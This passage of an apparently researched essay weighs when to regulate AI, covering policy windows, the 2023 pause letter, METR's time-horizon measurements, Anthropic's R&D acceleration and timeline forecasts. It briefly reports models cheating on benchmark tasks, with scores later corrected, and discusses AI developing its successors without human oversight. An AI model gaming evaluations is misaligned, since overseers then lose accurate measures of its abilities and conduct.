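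Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not against regulation, warn that an early rule may "prematurely freeze" categories that are still changing. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" covers the software that scans application forms as well as automated decisions to reject applicants. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others discourages companies from inventing better kinds of partial oversight. The EU nearly made a larger mistake of this kind with its AI Act. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted systems mostly by their intended purpose, which does not work for a model that can do almost anything. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the bill was still being negotiated, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models that an earlier law would have lacked.

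Restrictions can also take AI away from people who would use it for protection. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, argues that AI could help someone design a virus, but the same systems might help scientists develop vaccines quickly, including against natural outbreaks. Miotti could answer that he wants to ban superintelligence, which vaccine research may not need. The objection is stronger against broad limits on who may have capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw affects everyone who relies on the same model. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce for those few months, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then public access to the companies' own models, and then perhaps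 the movement of researchers.

The Trump administration has given similar reasons for refusing binding federal rules. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released that July, warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. An executive order in December 2025 argued that fifty different sets of state rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The administration also cites the race with China. It too believes in a closing window, as Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" shows, but it fears missing the chance to get there first. Khan's *Slippery slop* reports that by late 2026 Trump had promised "tremendous self-regulation" by the companies, and Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026)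 reports that he had also said in China that the US opposes "anything to control" AI.

Dean Ball opposes broad rules on AI but supports some specific ones. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* identifies him as the main staff drafter of the Action Plan, and he now works for OpenAI. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, although researchers have long done this. He compares it to a climate movement that began with carbon emissions and ended up suspicious of energy use in general. Yet he writes that it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws to prevent this worldwide. His position is close to Narayanan's, although they reach it from different starting points.

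Thierer's default depends on being able to repair the damage later. That is reasonable for most products, and he allows for exceptions where the case for serious harm is compelling. But people who say the window is closing claim that AI is such an exception, and the success of online shopping in the 1990s does not show that they are wrong. Leaving an industry alone is also an early choice made in ignorance, and the industry that grows up under it will defend it. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post, and it has changed that law only slightly, although politicians of both parties have complained about it for years.

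AI companies are subject to existing laws even without a new AI law. Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, points out that these include product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and that judges have let several lawsuits go ahead. These laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, which suits Thierer's approach, but they are not much help against a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

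Regulation can even speed a technology up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid, and the clear rules for small drones that regulators issued in 2016, after which registrations rose rapidly. They also list measures that would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. Bommasani and colleagues want several of the same measures because they think the window is closing. The disagreement over early rules is therefore mostly about restrictions on building and releasing models, and much less about rules that help people find out what is happening.

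### How policy windows open again

Those who expect another chance to legislate can draw on John Kingdon's theory of policy windows. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he spent several years in the late 1970s interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that three streams in policymaking run mostly independently of each other, and that policymakers seldom start with a problem and then look for the best solution.

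The first stream is problems, which officials notice through statistics, complaints or a sudden disaster. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and revise for years, often with no prospect of passing them. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change, and someone who has been waiting with a proposal joins all three streams. Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs. The window closes when attention moves on, when the officials who cared leave, or when nobody has a workable proposal to offer. Some windows open on a schedule, for instance when a law is due for renewal.

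The thalidomide disaster is a good example. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug damaged embryos, and more than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, before the company withdrew it in November 1961.

Americans largely escaped because one official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Frances Kelsey, kept sending back the application to sell thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey, who handled the application from September 1960, thought the safety evidence was inadequate. Doctors still gave the drug to thousands of American patients in loosely supervised trials, and the FDA later linked 17 births to it.

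Meanwhile Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. By the summer of 1962 his opponents had stripped his bill of most of its force. Then, on 15 July, the *Washington Post* reported what Kelsey had prevented. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and get FDA approval before selling it. They also had to report side effects and get consent from people in trials.

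The law was a poor fit for the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so requiring proof that drugs work would not by itself have kept it off the market. The law included that requirement because it was already in Kefauver's bill, but left out the patent reforms he wanted in order to lower prices. Legislators in a hurry use proposals that have already been drafted. This is a reason to draft good AI proposals now, even if no legislature will pass them yet, and to test them in places willing to try them.

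The response to thalidomide also depended on favorable conditions. The harm was visible, and doctors could trace it to one product. New cases stopped once the company withdrew the drug and people stopped taking it. The FDA also already had the power to refuse an application, which Congress had given it after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937. An AI accident might resemble this if it came from a model that its company could switch off, but no company could withdraw an open-weight model. Thalidomide harmed thousands of families but left their societies intact, whereas the loss of control that Christiano fears might leave no functioning legislature to respond.

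Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives some reason to expect AI accidents to be survivable. Its two authors disclaim any special knowledge of AI, but they have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful remedies are closer at hand. They interpret the Hugging Face attack the same way, as the work of dangerous software with no will of its own. Most AI accidents may well be like this, but learning from accidents works as a strategy only if the first very large one is too.

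### Deadlines that have already passed

People in AI have a long history of missed deadlines. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, hoped to make significant progress with ten men in two months. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, remembers someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Forecasts like these are easy to check, but a deadline for acting is harder to check because the chance to act may have been lost even if nothing terrible happens when the deadline passes.

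The best-known case is the pause letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The letter said governments should impose a pause if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Marcus and Musk. By September 2023, when the six months would have ended, no leading laboratory had announced such a pause, no government had ordered one, and Musk had founded his own AI company. Within a year of the letter, Google and Anthropic had both released models that they said outperformed GPT-4, and AI had not caused a catastrophe.

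The letter proposed a six-month pause. It did not predict a disaster by the end of those six months or say that pausing would be impossible later, so it is unfair to treat it as a false alarm, as critics sometimes do. A fairer check is to ask what people could have done in 2023 that they cannot do now.

Keeping the world at the level of GPT-4 is no longer possible, because anyone can download better open-weight models. Amodei thinks the time gained would have been of little use. Writing shared safety protocols is still possible, and people started on it soon after the letter. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs. In November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain announced a public institute to test advanced models. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to these steps. Trump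 revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a new president could issue a similar one.

Anthropic set a more explicit deadline in October 2024. "The Case for Targeted Regulation" urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks in advance was closing fast. The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then California and New York had passed laws on frontier models, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply, but Congress had not passed a frontier safety law. In September Amodei was again calling for urgent action, so he evidently thought the chance to regulate had outlasted the deadline. But Anthropic had set the deadline for acting before harm came, and the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, less than three months after it passed.

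## How far development has progressed

The first of the four premises has the most measurements behind it. Nobody seriously disputes that AI models can do far more than they could in 2023. It is harder to say how much more, or whether the pace is increasing, because the best models now pass most of the tests that researchers wrote for them. Companies also don't release some of their strongest models or the most informative data about them.

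### METR's time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as quickly as they can, and counts the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, describes the remaining steps. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. They then fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success:

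p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the probability that the model completes it, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is h, because at t = h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80 percent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter than h.

A model's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. On an older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a shallow curve (β of about 0.58), meaning that the model completed some very long tasks and failed some short ones. Extending the curve to 99 percent would give a horizon of about seven seconds.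 METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. The human times are for people new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would often need much less time.

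In January METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below use those estimates, which predate a correction METR made to its curve-fitting in March. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | METR's confidence interval |
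|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
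| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable at this length |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Changing the tasks cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, so progress between them looks faster, although neither model changed.

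Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 was within that easier range, so the later doublings probably represent larger improvements.

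### Why the chart stopped working at sixteen hours

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. With so few failures, one or two results can change the estimate a lot, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

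Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Mythos exhausted the tasks only at the 50 percent level, with plenty of room left at 80 percent and more at 95 percent. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80 percent horizon at 4 hours. This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks Mythos can reliably do two days' work. But the tasks still can't be used to compare one strong model with the next at the 50 percent level, which METR had used for its headline figures.

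Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive, since timing a person on a month-long task means paying for a month of work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member predicted that colleagues might not manage to write software tasks long enough to measure models through the end of 2026. The same essay describes agents writing imperfect versions of a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The measured horizon may therefore understate what the models can do on jobs with a very exact specification.

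*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, adds an index called the MCI to the existing time horizon measure. It also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, though these lengths are estimates. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on added tasks that call for judgement. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

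Training explains part of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but badly for tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The result on evaluation design would be more informative with a human comparison, since METR's specialists might also reject most of a capable newcomer's proposals. Even so, it is evidence against assuming that a model with a sixteen-hour horizon can do sixteen hours of any kind of work.

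Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks almost nothing of substance can be concluded from the original chart. The tasks hardly ever penalize mistakes, involve no other people or agents, and rarely limit resources, and he considers the sample of human professionals small and biased. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work and has found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the result as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Witkin's objections make the number of hours hard to interpret, but they are weaker against the trend, because GPT-4's successors completed the same unrealistic tasks that GPT-4 failed.

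### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, depends less on any single set of tasks. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Developers seldom run every model on every benchmark, so Epoch can't simply average the scores. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores in this formula:

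expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model that does well on a difficult benchmark gets a high C even if nobody tested it on the easy ones. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no natural unit, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double nearly three times a year, or about once every four months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023. The agreement is weak confirmation because the rule of thumb itself comes from METR's horizons.

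An index cannot be better than the benchmarks in it. A benchmark is saturated when most leading models answer nearly everything correctly. It can then no longer separate them, and errors in the test matter most. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was once the standard measure of general knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86 percent on it in 2023. A year later, Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5 percent of the questions contained an error. A gap between scores of 92 and 94 percent could therefore reflect which of the test's wrong answers each model had learned to give. METR had similar problems with its own tasks, and for the January revision it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat.

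OpenAI has proposed measuring models by perplexity, which doesn't rely on a set of questions that models may eventually all answer correctly. A model's perplexity is low when it assigns high probability to the words that actually come next in a text it has not seen. If the typical probability is one in ten, the perplexity is 10. OpenAI published its own figures and suggested that companies compare models this way when they set shared safety standards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ. Over the same period, METR's horizon rose from under four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity measures only pre-training, and most of the progress in those years came from post-training. Scores also depend on how each company splits text into tokens, so they are hard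 to compare between companies. Perplexity improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so pre-training has started to contribute again.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders normally measure the models that companies release. For the study of Anthropic that helped change Patel's mind, METR's staff could also see data on unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

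Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. METR estimates that the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the last year's progress would have taken about two years at the old rate. The 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error in one analysis, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate of a doubling compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the confidence interval for the scores because it also reflects the staff's doubts about everything else.

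The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. If only public models are counted, thezvi concedes, one can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. That is much harder to argue when the internal models are included. Anyone who relies on public releases would therefore notice an acceleration late.

An acceleration ratio can be large because the recent rate is high or because the earlier rate was low. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's early scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If so, the doubling reflects Anthropic's progress more than the frontier's, and 1.4 is the safer estimate for AI development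 as a whole.

AI's share of the acceleration is the least certain part. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, this means that if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both can be true, because money also buys researchers and experiments, and a good deal of it now buys AI.

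METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up came mainly from people who used AI as an assistant. METR found no clear evidence of a bottleneck in data, algorithms or computing power that would stop further progress within twelve months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it may have missed some.

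Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The full report ran to about a hundred pages, and the missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Helping others go faster is a reasonable worry for someone who thinks AI development is already too fast, but METR itself says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

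There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed this person's work. It also criticised Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The published benchmark result is the best public evidence that progress inside a leading laboratory has sped up. Outsiders have little evidence for the 80 percent figure beyond METR's own statement.

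### AI in the laboratories' own work

Estimates of how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic depend on what is measured. Employees who used the company's strongest internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this much extra code implies that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

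The largest figure comes from the staff survey, the measure furthest from the finished product, so there is good reason to be careful with it. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that this kind of survey provides little evidence about risk, partly because people judge their own gains badly. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at estimating their own speed.

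OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, estimates how often agents finish tasks in the company's own research without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code to run finished models.

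By these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks roughly two hours long, compared with sixteen hours or more for the best model on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the famous charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

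Part of that gap arises because the figures measure different people's time. METR's times come from people new to a project, and Naam himself mentions an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors more than two hours. If the full factor of ten applied, the benchmark extrapolation would be three or four times too high, which is well under a year of progress at the rates above. Naam also argues that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the charts predict. This objection is more important if it holds up, but it covers only a few months at one company.

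TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and that more research activity does not by itself show that science is moving faster. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth the effort. In October, the median researcher's use of them came to $2,400 a day at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Willingness to pay is better evidence than a self-estimate, although these researchers were spending their employer's money.

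METR has also tried to measure research output directly, on a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, and two of the six models made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, and a human contributor needs roughly 16 hours of work for each percent. The test was hard because experts had already improved the speedrun dozens of times, and newer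 models were out by the end of the year. But AI research often consists of similar work, and by that standard the agents were useful but unremarkable.

### Capable of what, and safe for whom

The evidence supports a fairly strong version of the first premise for work that a computer can check. The evidence is weaker for work that needs judgement, and models still fail too often for anyone to leave the main parts of AI research to them. None of the instruments tests whether a model does what its developers want. When METR staff correct a score because a model cheated, the time horizon becomes a better measure of ability but no longer reflects the cheating. Two models with the same time horizon could therefore differ greatly in how often they break rules.

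Low reliability is also less reassuring for safety than for employment. An employer needs work that is nearly always right, while an attacker can often try again and see at once whether an attempt worked. Five independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent. On tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results, though an attacker who fails against one target can move on to another.

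High capability does not establish danger either. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

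The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 matters if a company has promised to act when the figure reaches two, even though it makes no difference to how dangerous the models were. METR had better access than any outsider before it and still could not rule out 1.3 or 3, so nobody can tell from the measurements exactly when a threshold like this has been reached. Someone has to judge, and in August Anthropic did.

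## How much time the evidence leaves

A doubling time becomes a date only when someone picks the level of ability at which the window is supposed to close. Call that horizon H*, the longest present horizon H0 and the doubling time D. The time left is then

T = D × log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm counts the doublings between H0 and H*. In early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. If the window closes when a model can do a working month of 167 hours, that point was then 3.4 doublings away. Those doublings take about 10 months at 89 days each, 14 months at four months each, and 24 months at the older rate of seven months each. At 80 percent reliability, the same model's horizon was about 4 hours by Naam's figure, which leaves 5.4 doublings, or 22 months at four months each. Requiring the higher reliability therefore adds about eight months, and slowing the doubling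 time from four months to seven adds about ten.

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's chart with newer values in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to a working month would take 2.1 doublings, or between seven and eight months. Astra came out in September 2026, so that would be about April 2027.

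The human times in METR's new set of tasks are mostly estimates, so the 40-hour figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Because the trend is exponential, an error of that size moves the date by only one doubling time. This is why people who extrapolate the trend worry so little about its flaws. Naam himself notes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which is roughly two years at METR's latest rate.

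### From test tasks to real work

The starting values are much lower for the research tasks that OpenAI's staff hand to their agents. The agents succeed half the time on these tasks when they are about two hours long, and Naam puts the 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes. The table applies the formula to these values and METR's, with two targets (a working month and a working year of 2,000 hours) and two doubling times.

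| Start in autumn 2026 | Months to a working month, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, doubling every 7 months | Months to a working year, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (40 hours) | 7 | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success (2 hours) | 23 | 45 | 36 | 70 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success (16 minutes) | 33 | 65 | 46 | 90 |

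The estimates range from seven months to seven and a half years, and all assume steady exponential growth. Part of the gap between the rows is there because OpenAI timed experts and METR timed newcomers, so the rows are closer than they look. But at the faster rate, switching from METR's tasks to OpenAI's at the same 50 percent success rate adds about 16 months, more than the 13 months added by raising the target from a month to a year.

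It is also unclear whether the faster rate applies to real work. OpenAI gives success rates for March and October for two lengths of task. Fitting METR's curve to them puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The same fit puts the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. That agrees with Naam's complaint that reliability on real tasks is improving far more slowly than the forecasts assumed, although it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models got better. If they now hand over harder work, the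 agents have improved more than the figures show.

### Which horizon would end a window

Nobody has shown that any window closes when a model can complete tasks that take a person a working month, though that length is a convenient target. Three of the four windows (legislation, physical restraint and weapons rules) close for reasons with no fixed relation to task length.

The window for safe design has the strongest case for a time limit, since it might close once AI systems build their successors without people. But that depends on the hardest parts of that work, which METR's measure covers worst. On METR's new task of designing AI evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 produced the best result, which staff graded "borderline above the bar" but still not good enough to use. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. These grades show progress, but a few grades like these aren't enough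 to compute a doubling time.

Even with the right H*, T would overstate the time left to act, because measures take time to work. If a measure takes L months to have an effect, the last useful moment to decide on it is T − L months away. Christiano thinks the companies need perhaps six to twelve months to fix their security. They may already be too late if T is seven months, but could wait two years if T is three years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, so a law that took as long would come too late for about half of the dates in the table.

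### Why the forecasts differ by decades

Published forecasts vary far more than the figures in the table. The best-known forecast of a short timeline is "AI 2027", a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who worked on the scenario, describes coding agents becoming good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passing the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arriving by early 2028. In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central estimates as May 2031 for an AI that writes software almost entirely by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, after putting the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

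The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is at the other end. It surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. As of late July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

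| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" | April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AI that writes software almost by itself | May 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| FRI, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
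| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions. Metaculus counts a system as weakly general if it can pass an undemanding version of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. Its definition of the first general AI system also requires assembling a complicated model car from instructions, which takes a robot. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, and the stricter definition adds four years to the forecast. FRI's definition of AGI doesn't require a robot, but the system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could automate most of AI research, and so raise all of Christiano's worries, while still being worse than a very good judge or negotiator.

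FRI's 2050 date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median panellist gave this an 80 percent chance, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is very roughly 40 percent, and its unconditional median is later than 2050. People who cite 2050 as the experts' date for AGI usually leave out this condition. But a median of 2050 also leaves a lot of room for early dates, and how reassuring it is depends on how much of the probability falls before 2030.

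What remains is mostly a disagreement about whether AI research speeds itself up. The formula for T assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

T = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

With D at 3.6 months and r at 0.9, the 5.6 doublings from a working week to a working year take 16 months instead of 20. The total time never exceeds D / (1 − r), or 36 months, however many doublings it includes, so taken literally, the model implies an infinite horizon within three years. If r is 1.1, because each step is harder than the last, the working year takes 26 months and the total has no limit. Two forecasters can therefore agree on nearly everything that has happened so far but differ by decades on when superintelligence will arrive, because one assumes an r of 0.9 and the other 1.1.

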